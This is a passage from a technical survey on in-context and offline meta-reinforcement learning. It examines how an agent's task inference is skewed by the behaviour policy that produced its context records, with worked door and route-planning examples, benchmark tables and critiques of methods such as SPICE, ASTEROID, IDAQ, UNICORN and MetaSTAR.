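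The number in effect labels the skill of the behaviour policy. It could help a model tell early trips from late ones even if their order were lost, although the tests kept the order. Zhang and colleagues justify it differently, arguing that a value estimate is a less noisy signal than a complete return. Their proof requires the true expected return from the current state and context. But the training label is the same for every state that a saved version visited, however far the agent was from the goal, so the proof doesn't directly cover the method as trained.

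The gains over Algorithm Distillation were modest in two maze-like tasks. Average return on 20 new layouts rose from 0.929 to 0.945 in the easier task and from 0.865 to 0.902 in the harder one. Unstable episodes fell from 3.4% to 1.6% in the easier task and from 15.8% to 13.2% in the harder one. These differences are small compared with the variation between layouts. In the harder task, Algorithm Distillation's return had a standard deviation of 0.124 across layouts.

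### Combining a learned prior with the context

A model can also keep what it learned in training separate from what it reads in the context. In SPICE, the method that Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026) present in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, several value networks estimate each action's value. Their average serves as the prior estimate $\mu_0$, and their disagreement gives its variance $v_0$. In a bandit, the estimate for an arm after $n$ pulls with an average reward of $\hat\mu$ is

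$$m=\frac{N\mu_0+n\hat\mu}{N+n},\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2}{N+n},\qquad N=\frac{\sigma^2}{v_0},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the rewards. The prior therefore counts as $N$ imaginary pulls. When it can explore, the agent picks the arm with the highest $m+\beta_t\sqrt{v}$, with $\beta_t=\sqrt{2\log t}$ at step $t$, which favours arms it knows little about.

In the two-door record, four pulls of the left door gave one payoff. If the prior estimate for that door is 0.6 and counts as four pulls, the new estimate is (4 × 0.6 + 1)/8 = 0.425. The formula doesn't treat the demonstrator's preference for the left door as a sign that the door is good. This prevents an uninformed demonstrator's habit from misleading SPICE in that way, but it also means that SPICE makes no use of what an informed demonstrator knew.

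In tasks with several states, SPICE gives a recorded step more weight if its state resembles the current one. It compares states using features that training is meant to shape around action values, which matter more here than surface similarity. The evidence from each step can be a single reward, or several rewards plus an estimate of those still to come. When several rewards are used, the later ones depend on the old policy's choices, so they can be stale. The guarantee for tasks with several states excludes this problem by assuming that the evidence equals the optimal action value on average.

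For bandits, Berkes and colleagues bound the total reward lost over $K$ pulls, compared with always choosing the best arm, by

$$\sum_{a\neq\star}\left(\frac{32\sigma^2\log K}{\Delta_a^2}+4N_a\,|\mu_{0,a}-\mu_a|\right)+O(1).$$

The sum covers every arm except the best, and $\Delta_a$ is how much worse arm $a$ is than the best arm. The second term is the penalty for a wrong prior, and it doesn't grow with $K$.

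That loss can still be very large, and the second term doesn't include errors about the best arm. Suppose the left door pays 0.4 on average and the prior estimate for it is correct. The right door pays 0.6, but its prior estimate is 0.2, and each estimate counts as 100 pulls. The second term is then zero. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, however, the agent pulls the left door about 14,000 times before it tries the right one, and the bound can only include the resulting loss in its $O(1)$ constant.

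The experiments used deliberately poor training data. In five-armed bandits, the labels were random arms. SPICE performed almost as well as a standard exploration algorithm, while DPT lost about 100 times as much reward. The standard algorithm needs no training, so this result shows that SPICE can recover from a poor prior, not that the prior helped. In Dark-Room, the behaviour was random and the label was the last action in the context. SPICE earned high returns on new goals and DPT earned almost nothing. DPT learned only from labels, which contained no information about the goal, whereas SPICE also learned from the rewards.

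### Training on the model's own histories

A model trained on other policies' histories sees a different kind of history in use, because its own episodes gradually fill the context. Lee and colleagues list this among the mismatches that DPT faces. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) proposed using the model itself to collect the training contexts.

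The ASTEROID method needs an expert that can see the hidden task during training. In each round, the current model attempts a task for several episodes, and the expert then completes the same task. The model's episodes become the context and the expert's actions become the labels. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors, the first version of the model guesses and is right a third of the time. The next round includes contexts in which the model tried door A and failed, and the expert then opens B or C. After that round, if the model's first attempt fails, its second succeeds half the time. After another round, it learns to open the last door once the other two have failed.

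Poddar and colleagues compare the trained model with posterior sampling over $K$ episodes. If the model's average error on its own histories is $\epsilon$, the gap is of order $\epsilon K$. A model with the same average error on a fixed set of other policies' histories can have a gap of order $\epsilon K^2$. The linear result assumes the following:

- **Compliance.** The contexts and the expert's labels come from independent sources.
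- **Coverage.** The training data cover the histories that the model itself produces.
- **Bounded cost.** No single episode can cost more than a fixed amount.

The quadratic term comes from errors that lead to more errors. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 in each episode, and its first mistake produces a history so unfamiliar that it fails in every later episode too. Over 40 episodes, it fails in about seven on average. If it had learned to recover from its own mistakes, it would fail in only 0.4 on average. An offline model that handles unfamiliar histories well may avoid this quadratic growth in errors.

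How the expert labels the model's histories also matters. In Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, the expert gives a correction at each step. Poddar and colleagues found that a standard method of this kind did worse than plain imitation, because the corrections pointed to different possible goals and the model switched between them. ASTEROID instead uses a whole expert trajectory after each context, which teaches the model to stick to one goal.

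Across 11 environments, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of competing methods within a fixed exploration budget. DPT almost never succeeded at getting a simulated four-legged robot to a hidden goal, despite having as much training data as ASTEROID. Most of its random contexts probably never reached a goal and so contained little information. But ASTEROID can't learn from weak data alone, because it depends on a strong expert and keeps only the expert's successful trajectories. Like DPT, it can't learn to listen for the tiger if the expert never does.

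### Weak training data and misleading records in use

DIT, in-context Q-learning, QTPT and SPICE aim to reduce the need for good training data. Models trained with these methods may still fail to reject a misleading record in use, so learning from weak data and rejecting misleading records need separate tests.

| Method | Data needed for training | Records in context during tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Any behaviour, with optimal labels | Own episodes; records from randomly generated policies |
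| DIT | Behaviour with reasonable rewards | Own episodes; records from random policies and experts |
| In-context Q-learning | Learning histories or unordered trajectories | Own episodes |
| QTPT | Any behaviour with good coverage | Own history; histories from one task or several |
| Context value | Learning histories with measured returns | Own episodes |
| SPICE | Random behaviour and labels | Own episodes; bandit records from random policies |
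| ASTEROID | Strong expert that knows the task | Own episodes |

DIT has the clearest tests of a model given poor records at test time. In Dark-Room, it performed about as well as DPT when given a random policy's trajectories. But those trajectories came from the current task, and a random policy doesn't consistently favour a wrong action. A stale record from a competent policy with a different goal would be harder to reject.

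Lin, Xiong and colleagues come closer to that case by comparing contexts from one task with contexts that mix several. They point out that if two tasks look the same but reward opposite actions, the agent can't tell from a mixed history which task it now faces. But their comparison varies the task the records come from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the demonstrator.

Even perfect training on weak data wouldn't teach a model to reject stale records if every training context came from the current task. Suppose a record shows 20 pulls of the left door and 12 payoffs. If the good door has a payoff rate of 0.6 and the other has a rate of 0.4, the probability that the left door is good is 0.84. If the doors have swapped payoff rates since the record was made, the model will still give 0.84, no matter how clumsy the behaviour in its training data was.

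Exploration can correct the mistake later. For SPICE, 20 stale pulls have the same effect on the estimate as a wrong prior that counts as 20 pulls, so new evidence eventually outweighs them. ASTEROID's linear guarantee doesn't cover this case, because its model starts with an empty context in both training and use and hasn't learned to handle histories that contain someone else's record.

Training on stale records would make the model more cautious from the start. If 30% of the records in its training data were stale because the doors had since swapped, the correct probability for the left door would be 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.64. The model would then discount every record equally, including the 70% that were still valid, unless something in the context showed which were stale.

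## Separating the task from the behaviour policy in learned task representations

Another way to limit a demonstrator's influence is to compress the context before passing it to the policy. Context-based offline meta-reinforcement learning, which learns across tasks that each have their own set of records, does this with an encoder. The encoder is a network that turns a few transitions (recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state) from a new task into a short list of numbers, the task vector $z$. The policy then picks actions with probability $\pi(a\mid s,z)$. If $z$ held only information about the task, it wouldn't matter which policy had collected the transitions.

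Many of these systems build on PEARL, an earlier method that gathers its training data by acting. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how PEARL updates its vector as new transitions arrive, and criticises it for ignoring their order.

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) explain in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that each task's records in the offline training data usually come from a different behaviour policy. The encoder can therefore tell tasks apart by the recorded actions as well as by the rewards and dynamics. Suppose the delivery company has logs from 20 cities, with one driver per city. If each driver has her own habits, the encoder can recognise the city by those habits and never learn to use the travel times. It then produces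 the wrong city's vector when given a log from a visiting driver. This is a context shift, because the context comes from a different behaviour policy than the training contexts did.

### Five tasks with one action each

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to a small example. Several tasks share one state, and in each task one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The data for each task come from an expert who always took the rewarded action. With five tasks and five actions, the data contain five kinds of record, all showing a reward of 1.

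Now an agent gets five one-step attempts at one of these tasks without knowing which. Its first guess is rewarded one time in five, and the best possible agent, which never repeats a failed action, averages a return of 3. As with the expert who always opened the door to the gold, the data suggest that every action is rewarded, which would give a return of 5. With $v$ tasks and $v$ attempts, the return suggested by the data exceeds the real one by at least $(v-1)/2$.

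An encoder that has learned to recognise tasks by the action alone does much worse. If the agent tries action 2, the encoder identifies the task as task 2 and the policy takes action 2 again, whether or not it was rewarded. The agent repeats its first guess, like the learners that Swamy and colleagues tested, and averages 1 over its five attempts. An encoder that does read the rewards can also go wrong, because its training data contains no failed actions and so doesn't determine what vector it produces after a failure.

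### Choosing which new context to trust

Wang, Zhang and colleagues respond by keeping such failures away from the encoder. Their method, IDAQ, leaves the trained encoder alone and controls which of the agent's own episodes it reads:

1. The agent draws several task vectors from the encoder's prior, its distribution before it has any context, and plays an episode with each.
2. IDAQ scores how unfamiliar each episode looks compared with the training data, and sets a threshold that a chosen share of them pass.
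3. The encoder reads the episodes that passed and updates its distribution over task vectors.
4. The agent draws a vector from the new distribution and plays again. The episode joins the context only if it passes the threshold, and the step repeats.

In the five-task example, an agent with a perfect filter keeps guessing until an action succeeds. That success looks exactly like a training record, so the encoder identifies the task. But the agent has discarded the information in its failures. If it guesses afresh each time, it averages about 2.3 successes over five attempts, instead of the 3 it would average by ruling out failed actions, and a third of the time it never finds the right action.

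The method needs a score for unfamiliarity, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried three. For the first two, they trained several models to predict rewards and next states, then measured either how wrong the predictions were or how much they differed between models. The second score fails in the five-task example because every model has learned to predict a reward of 1 for every action, so the predictions are wrong but don't differ. The third score treats a low return as a sign of unfamiliarity, on the reasoning that a policy trained offline does badly in situations its data didn't cover.

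The return-based score worked best on six of eight sets of tasks and came within 0.02 of the best on the other two. In a larger test on 50 sets of robot-arm tasks, with returns scaled so that the expert's is 1, IDAQ averaged 0.73. FOCAL, the encoder training method that IDAQ builds on, averaged 0.53 when given all the agent's own episodes and 0.67 when given an expert's records of the new task. Filtering the agent's own episodes worked about as well as supplying good demonstrations.

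Filtering episodes by return suits training data from medium or expert policies. If the data came from random policies, low-return episodes would be familiar to the encoder, and the filter would discard episodes it could have used. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues also object that on a task outside the training range, every episode may look unfamiliar, leaving the agent with no context. This applies less to IDAQ, whose relative threshold always accepts some of the first episodes. The risk with IDAQ is that the encoder treats the highest-scoring episodes as familiar even when none of them are. IDAQ also scores only episodes the agent has just played on the current task. If the filter were applied to stale records, one from a skilled demonstrator with another goal could have a high return and pass.

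### What the vector should keep

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, state what an encoder ought to learn. They divide the context $X$ into $X_b$, the states and actions, which mostly reflect the behaviour policy, and $X_t$, the rewards and next states, which depend only on the task once the state and action are known. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. For the vector $Z$ it splits into two parts:

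$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)+I(Z;X_b).$$

The first part is the information the vector carries about outcomes, given the demonstrator's states and actions. The second is the information it carries about those states and actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the vector's information about the task lies between the first part and the sum of both. An encoder should therefore keep the first part and drop whatever in the second reflects only the behaviour policy. Some of the second part may be worth keeping, because tasks with different dynamics or starting points lead to different states regardless of the policy.

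The encoder still needs the actions as input, since a reward of 0 is uninformative without the action that produced it. It should use the actions to interpret the outcomes, but not as evidence about the task in themselves. This corresponds to keeping the outcome product in the task-belief formula and dropping the action product.

In the five-task example, an encoder that met this aim by completely ignoring the demonstrators' choices would give all five tasks the same vector. The reward is always 1, so the first part is zero, while the second part can be as large as $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, which is enough to identify the task. Better training can't fix this unless the data also include some action that leads to different outcomes in different tasks. Mixed-quality data can include such actions, because a learner's early attempts contain mistakes.

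### Contrastive training

Contrastive training pulls vectors from the same task together and pushes vectors from different tasks apart. FOCAL, from 2021, does this with the loss

$$\mathbb{1}\{i=j\}\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\mathbb{1}\{i\neq j\}\,\frac{\beta}{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ come from tasks $i$ and $j$, and $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. Any difference between the contexts can lower this loss, including a difference in drivers. Li, Zhang and colleagues show that it maximises both parts of the information together. Three later methods try to favour the first part:

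- **CORRO** (2022) compares transitions that have the same state and action but outcomes from different tasks, so the encoder can only use the outcomes. Real records rarely contain such pairs, and a generator has to invent them.
- **CSRO** (2023) keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty when another network can guess the vector from the states and actions alone.
- **UNICORN** (2024), from Li, Zhang and colleagues, combines FOCAL's loss with a decoder that has to predict the reward and next state from the state, the action and the vector.

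Their test of context shift is the most direct available. For each new task, they collected contexts using policies from all the tasks, saved at every stage of training. For three of the six environments, the table compares the returns from these contexts with the returns from contexts recorded by the task's own behaviour policies. Prompt-DT is a Decision Transformer that reads the recorded steps directly, without an encoder.

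| Method | Cheetah direction, own / all | Ant direction, own / all | Walker dynamics, own / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN (self-supervised) | 1,307 / 1,296 | 267 / 236 | 419 / 407 |
| CSRO | 1,180 / 458 | 276 / 233 | 310 / 279 |
| CORRO | 704 / 245 | 148 / 120 | 277 / 213 |
| FOCAL | 1,186 / 861 | 217 / 173 | 308 / 286 |
| Prompt-DT | 1,176 / −25 | 1 / 0 | 185 / 156 |

UNICORN lost little in these environments, but the older methods don't rank as the theory predicts. With the shifted contexts, FOCAL scored higher than CORRO in five of the six environments and about the same in the sixth, although Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that FOCAL should be less robust. FOCAL also beat CSRO by a wide margin on the cheetah task.

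Prompt-DT's collapse on the cheetah task resembles the copying seen in language model agents. An agent that ran whichever way the recorded robot ran would be wrong about as often as right, and would average close to zero. When the researchers gave a similar transformer a UNICORN vector instead of the raw record, it scored 1,186 with the shifted contexts, compared with 652 with a FOCAL vector. An encoder can therefore protect a sequence model from a misleading demonstration, but how well it does so depends heavily on how it was trained.

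### Making the demonstrator's actions hard to guess

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues start from the actions. If a vector reveals the behaviour policy, anyone who knows the vector can predict the recorded actions closely, and if it doesn't, the predictions will be spread out. They measure the spread with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces actions from a state, a task vector and random noise, while the discriminator tries to tell them from recorded ones. The encoder then minimises

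$$-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the generated actions and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$ is a loss like FOCAL's. The first term rewards a wide spread, which means high entropy. It approximates minimising the information between vector and behaviour policy, because that information equals the policy's entropy, which the encoder can't change, minus its entropy once the vector is known. In the five-task example the two terms would pull in opposite directions, since the only way to hide the action is to forget the task.

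The tests used eight simulated robot environments, with scores scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The agent read either records from the task's behaviour policy or episodes it had gathered itself. When an ant robot had to reach goals farther away than any in training, the new method scored 79 with the behaviour policy's records and 49 with its own episodes, while FOCAL fell from 61 to 29. The entropy term therefore kept the agent ahead of FOCAL but did not remove the drop. The method did best in seven of the eight environments when it used its own episodes on tasks outside the training range, though its lead was statistically significant in only four.

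Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues expected the entropy term to help most when the experts for different tasks behave differently. The gain from the term correlated with the distance between expert policies, at 0.75 for tasks inside the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it, but neither correlation was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058 and 0.086).

### Learning the vector from predictions

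MetaSTAR, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gets its vector from a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The model compresses each state and the preceding reward into a code $e_t$. A transformer reads the codes and actions so far, summarises them as $h_t$ and predicts the next code. An extra query at the end of the sequence gathers the task vector. The main training signal is

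$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\!\big(1,\;\mathrm{KL}\big[q(e_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})\,\|\,p(e_{t+1}\mid h_t)\big]\big),$$

where $q$ is the code distribution for what actually happened, $p$ is the prediction, and the KL divergence measures the gap between them. The model has to predict outcomes but gets no credit for predicting actions, which favours the first part of the information. MetaSTAR adds FOCAL's loss to keep tasks apart, then trains its policy partly on imagined trajectories, with a penalty on unsupported values like that of conservative Q-learning. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains an encoder through predicted latent states, but without reconstructing the original ones.

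Qian and colleagues prove that if the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon$, two behaviour policies on the same task lead to vector distributions that differ by less than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. However, the loss above has a floor of 1, so reducing the gap below 1 does not lower the loss. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is 1.41, which is uninformative because the distance they use never exceeds 1. The proof also assumes that the vectors are well calibrated for every behaviour policy, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

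The experimental results provide better support. When an ant robot had to run in a new direction, MetaSTAR's return was 236 with recorded contexts and 230 with contexts it collected itself, while the next best method scored 149 with its own. In a sparse-reward navigation task, MetaSTAR scored 21 with its own contexts, about twice the next best but half its score of 42 with recorded ones. It did slightly worse than UNICORN in two of the four environments with frequent rewards. These returns are averages over three runs. Removing the world-model loss generally lowered returns. Because the new contexts came from the agent's own exploration, the results don't show how MetaSTAR would handle a demonstrator who had been pursuing a different goal.

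### A vector that moves during training

Encoder and policy usually train in alternation, which creates a mismatch of its own. Each time the encoder changes, it assigns new vectors to the same tasks, and the policy has learned to act on the old ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this task representation shift. They bound the change in return over one round of updates by

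$$J_2-J_1\;\ge\;\Delta-\frac{2R_{\max}L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,2|Z_2-Z^*|+|Z_2-Z_1|\,\big].$$

$\Delta$ is how much the policy would have improved if it had ideal vectors $Z^*$. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the encoder's outputs before and after the update, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $L$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the vector. Earlier analyses considered only the distance to the ideal. The last term adds a penalty for the change from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$, so an update that improves the encoder can still lower the return if the policy hasn't improved enough to offset it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the denominator multiplies these distances by 10,000, which makes the bound far too loose to set a training schedule.

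Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore varied how often the encoder was updated relative to the policy. The usual schedule, with one encoder update per policy update, was not the best on any of their benchmarks. Updating the encoder once every two or three policy updates helped more often than updating it more than once per policy update, and saved time. Training the encoder first and then freezing it removes the shift completely, but on the ant task this did clearly worse than training both together. All these tests used contexts from the offline data, so they don't show whether a steadier vector also works better when the context comes from a new demonstrator.

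Papers on these encoders, including those on the entropy method and MetaSTAR, show a popular kind of evidence: two-dimensional plots in which vectors from each task form neat clusters. The same study casts doubt on this evidence, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that encoders with less tidy clusters could lead to higher returns.

In later work, Qian and colleagues mention the shift but train the world model before the policy, much like the arrangement that did poorly on the ant task. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study a mismatch that remains after training. Even a clean encoder gives a task outside the training range a vector that the policy was not trained on. Their method, PLATO, starts from CSRO's encoder and creates invented tasks by pushing training vectors away from their average,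 moving those at the edge the most. Several learned models generate short trajectories for these tasks, and steps on which the models' predictions differ count less in the policy's training. In all eight environments, PLATO had a higher average return than five other methods on tasks outside the training range. Jeong and colleagues assume that new tasks lie farther out than the training tasks, and they don't claim that the method transfers to a different kind of task.

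### What an encoder loses by ignoring choices

A skilled demonstrator's choices may be the only evidence about the task in a record. Suppose one of five rooms holds a reward, and a record ends as the demonstrator enters a room, before any reward appears. An encoder that ignores choices learns nothing about which room holds the reward, so its agent picks the right one 20% of the time. If the demonstrator knew the right room and entered it with probability 0.9, an agent that chooses the same room as the demonstrator is right 90% of the time.

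If the record instead comes from an earlier task with the reward in another room, and the demonstrator's rare mistakes were spread evenly, an agent that follows the record is right only 2.5% of the time. Following is therefore better on the first attempt whenever more than a fifth of the records come from the current task. With sparse rewards, an encoder that ignores the demonstrator's choices can do worse than one that uses them, even when most of the records are stale. Following has less of an advantage if the agent has several attempts, because an agent that trusts a stale record may take a long time to stop following it.

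None of these studies set out to measure what is lost by ignoring the behaviour policy's choices, and their results give only indirect evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on ant-robot data of different quality. With expert data, CORRO scored −4 and FOCAL 229, but ignoring the expert's choices may not explain the gap, because CORRO also failed on random data, where the choices reveal nothing about the task and FOCAL still scored 67. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute CORRO's failure to its generator, which struggles to produce outcomes when the tasks' records barely overlap. In the tests by Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues on tasks outside the training range, an offline version of PEARL with no entropy term slightly outscored the entropy method in two environments (82 against 79, and 61 against 60) when both were given the behaviour policy's own records. These gaps are smaller than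 the variation between runs, and the two encoders also learn from different objectives.

Comparing CSRO with FOCAL in Qian and colleagues' results comes closer, because CSRO's objective is FOCAL's plus a penalty on information about states and actions. The table shows both methods' returns in the four sparse-reward environments.

| Environment | FOCAL, recorded contexts | CSRO, recorded contexts | FOCAL, own contexts | CSRO, own contexts |
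|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 28 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheetah speed | 242 | 169 | 196 | 137 |
| Hopper | 88 | 83 | 84 | 79 |
| Walker | 76 | 75 | 76 | 75 |

CSRO scored lower with recorded contexts in all four, as expected if the penalty removes useful evidence. But it also scored lower with recorded contexts when rewards were frequent, by 116 to 28 in the walker environment, and it did no better than FOCAL when the agents gathered their own contexts. The penalty may just have made training worse in these runs. In the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, CSRO beat FOCAL by 276 to 217 on the ant task, also with recorded contexts.

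A proper test would keep the encoder and data fixed, vary the penalty strength and reward sparsity, and use contexts from demonstrators skilled at the current task and from demonstrators skilled at other tasks. If the drawback is real, a stronger penalty should reduce performance most when rewards are sparse and the demonstrator is skilled at the current task, and it should improve performance when the demonstrator had a different goal.

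## Detecting a mismatch from the context

Whether an agent should follow a demonstration depends on who produced it and for what task, but few records include that information. The agent can still check its context for signs of a mismatch, using tests that differ in what they require and what they can detect.

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Outcomes in the record and a trusted model of the task | Changed roads or rewards | A new demonstrator on the same roads |
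| Change-point detection | A record in time order | When the roads or the demonstrator changed | Which side of the change suits the agent |
| Importance weights | Action probabilities of the old and current policies | How far the two policies differ | Changed roads or rewards |
| Removing a record | Fresh trials with and without it | Whether it helps or harms now | The reason |

### Doubting the demonstrator

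In the two-door example, a reader who assumed the demonstrator was informed became almost certain (0.9997) that the left door was good after seeing four choices of that door and one payoff. Suppose the reader also considers a demonstrator who always picks the same door out of habit, whichever door is good. The habit is equally likely to be left or right. The reader initially considers the two kinds of demonstrator equally likely, and each door equally likely to be good, so each of the four combinations of demonstrator and good door has a prior probability of 1/4.

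For each combination, the reader multiplies the probability of the choices by the probability of the outcomes. An informed demonstrator picks left four times with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 if left is good and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if right is good. A demonstrator with a habit does so with probability 0.5 in both cases, because that is the chance that the habit is to go left. One payoff in four pulls has probability 0.0384 if left is good and 0.0864 if right is good, as before. The last two columns repeat the calculation for eight choices of left and two payoffs.

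| Demonstrator, good door | Four choices × one payoff | Share | Eight choices × two payoffs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, left | 0.6561 × 0.0384 = 0.02519 | 28.8% | 0.4305 × 0.001475 = 0.000635 | 12.4% |
| Informed, right | 0.0001 × 0.0864 = 0.00001 | 0.0% | 0.00000001 × 0.007465 ≈ 0 | 0.0% |
| Habit, left | 0.5 × 0.0384 = 0.01920 | 21.9% | 0.5 × 0.001475 = 0.000737 | 14.4% |
| Habit, right | 0.5 × 0.0864 = 0.04320 | 49.3% | 0.5 × 0.007465 = 0.003732 | 73.1% |

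The equal priors cancel, so each share is the product divided by the total of its column. Adding the two rows in which left is good gives a belief that left is good of 0.51 after four choices and 0.27 after eight. A reader who never doubted the demonstrator would instead grow more confident in the left door, reaching odds of 8.5 million to 1 after eight choices.

The calculation also lowers the probability that the demonstrator was informed, from 0.5 to 0.29 and then to 0.12. Most of the later drop comes from the missing payoffs, but the consistency of the choices also contributes. An informed demonstrator would pick the wrong door one time in ten, so eight identical choices are slightly more likely from a demonstrator acting out of habit.

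Doubt lets an agent correct a mistake much sooner. If right is the good door, an agent that starts from 0.51 needs five pulls of its own, on average, to reverse its belief, instead of 100.

These figures depend on the prior probability the reader gave to the habit. If it had been 1% instead of 50%, the reader's belief in the left door would have been 0.98 after four choices and still 0.94 after eight. A reader who gave the habit zero probability could not discover it from a record of any length.

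### Prediction errors and change points

A simpler check compares the recorded outcomes with what a model of the task predicts. If left were the good door, it would pay off on 60% of pulls. The chance of at most one payoff in four pulls would then be 18%, so that result would give little reason for suspicion. The chance of at most two payoffs in eight pulls would be only 5%, which is about where many statistical tests would reject the claim that left is the good door.

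Comparing a record with the model's predictions can reveal a mismatch only if the model is more up to date than the record. If the route planner learned its travel times from last year's log, that log will match its predictions even if the bridge closed yesterday. This check also can't detect a change of driver on unchanged roads, because the new driver's times for each leg still match the predictions. The planner could predict her turns instead, but a surprising turn might be better or worse than the one the old driver would have made.

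Change-point detection looks for when a sequence starts to follow a different rule. Run and Ding treat it as one way to check whether earlier context is still valid. Suppose last year's driver turned into River Lane on 10% of her trips over the bridge, and before each trip there is a 1% chance that a driver who always takes River Lane replaces her. One River Lane trip raises the probability of a replacement to 9%, a second in a row raises it to 53%, and a third to 92%. If every rate of turning into River Lane is equally likely for the new driver, the third trip raises it to only 75%.

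What a break indicates depends on which sequence the detector monitors. A break in the driver's turns suggests a new driver, and a break in the time for a single leg suggests a changed road, but a break in total times could mean either.

Retrieval makes a mismatch harder to detect, because the records may arrive out of order and without dates. If every retrieved record comes from before the change, the agent has no break to find. Even if it does find the break, it can't tell from that alone which records to keep, because the earlier trips may suit this winter's floods better than the later ones.

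### What choices alone can't settle

Without the payoffs, the reader cannot tell some demonstrators apart. Suppose the demonstrator is not one with a habit but one who is reliably mistaken and picks the bad door 90% of the time. When right is good, this demonstrator picks left with probability 0.9 at every step, as an informed one does when left is good. If the reader starts out thinking these two cases equally likely, its belief stays at 0.5 after any number of choices. If it also sees one payoff in four pulls, its belief is 0.31, the same as from the payoffs alone.

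Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy, which is enough to prove the claim. They assume the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observations can't help. They add that watching the same person in many other environments wouldn't necessarily help either.

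An agent that acts on its guess about the reward can do very badly. Whatever it does, the observed behaviour fits some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program, the simplest explanations include useless ones. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person is rewarded for whatever they do. A sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, with the opposite reward and a planner that seeks the worst outcome, like the mistaken demonstrator at the doors. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest.

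Researchers have mostly responded by adding assumptions about rationality, which the theorem allows. A common one is that people choose better actions more often but make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption fails when someone repeats the same mistake, as a person who always goes left does. Other methods infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. These assumptions may be reasonable, but observed behaviour alone can't establish them.

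The theorem is less of an obstacle if the agent's goal is specified and the record includes outcomes. A route planner meant to save time can judge the old driver's trips by how long they took, even if her goals are unknown. The theorem is still an obstacle if the planner treats her choices as evidence of what its own goal should be.

### Comparing the policies' action probabilities

If the agent knows how likely each recorded action was under both the old policy and its own, it can measure the difference between them directly. The importance weight of a trajectory $\tau_i$ and the effective sample size of a set of trajectories are

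$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\beta$ the behaviour policy. A weight above 1 means that the agent would produce the trajectory more often than the old policy did. Averaging the recorded returns with these weights estimates the return of the current policy, provided that the task is unchanged. If all the weights are equal, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of trajectories, and if one trajectory has all the weight, it is 1.

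Suppose the route planner takes the ring road and the bridge equally often, and always follows the bridge with River Lane. In last year's log, each of the 90 ring-road trips has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The nine trips by Market Street have zero weight, and the single River Lane trip has a weight of (0.5/0.1) × (1/0.1) = 50. The weighted average is 24 minutes, which is correct, but the effective sample size is only about 4 out of 100 because the River Lane trip, which reflects one morning's traffic, carries half the total weight.

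A high effective sample size can also be misleading. The old driver had a 37% chance of making 100 trips without taking River Lane. If the log has 90 trips by the ring road and ten by Market Street, only the ring-road trips have any weight, and their weights are equal. Dividing by the total weight then gives an estimate of 30 minutes with an effective sample size of 90. The estimate looks reliable but is six minutes too long. The average weight is a warning sign. It should be close to 1 but is only 0.5, because the planner takes River Lane half the time and the log has no River Lane trips.

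Longer trajectories make the problem much worse because the weights multiply at every step, as the mismatch term does in the bound by Lin, Bai and Mei.

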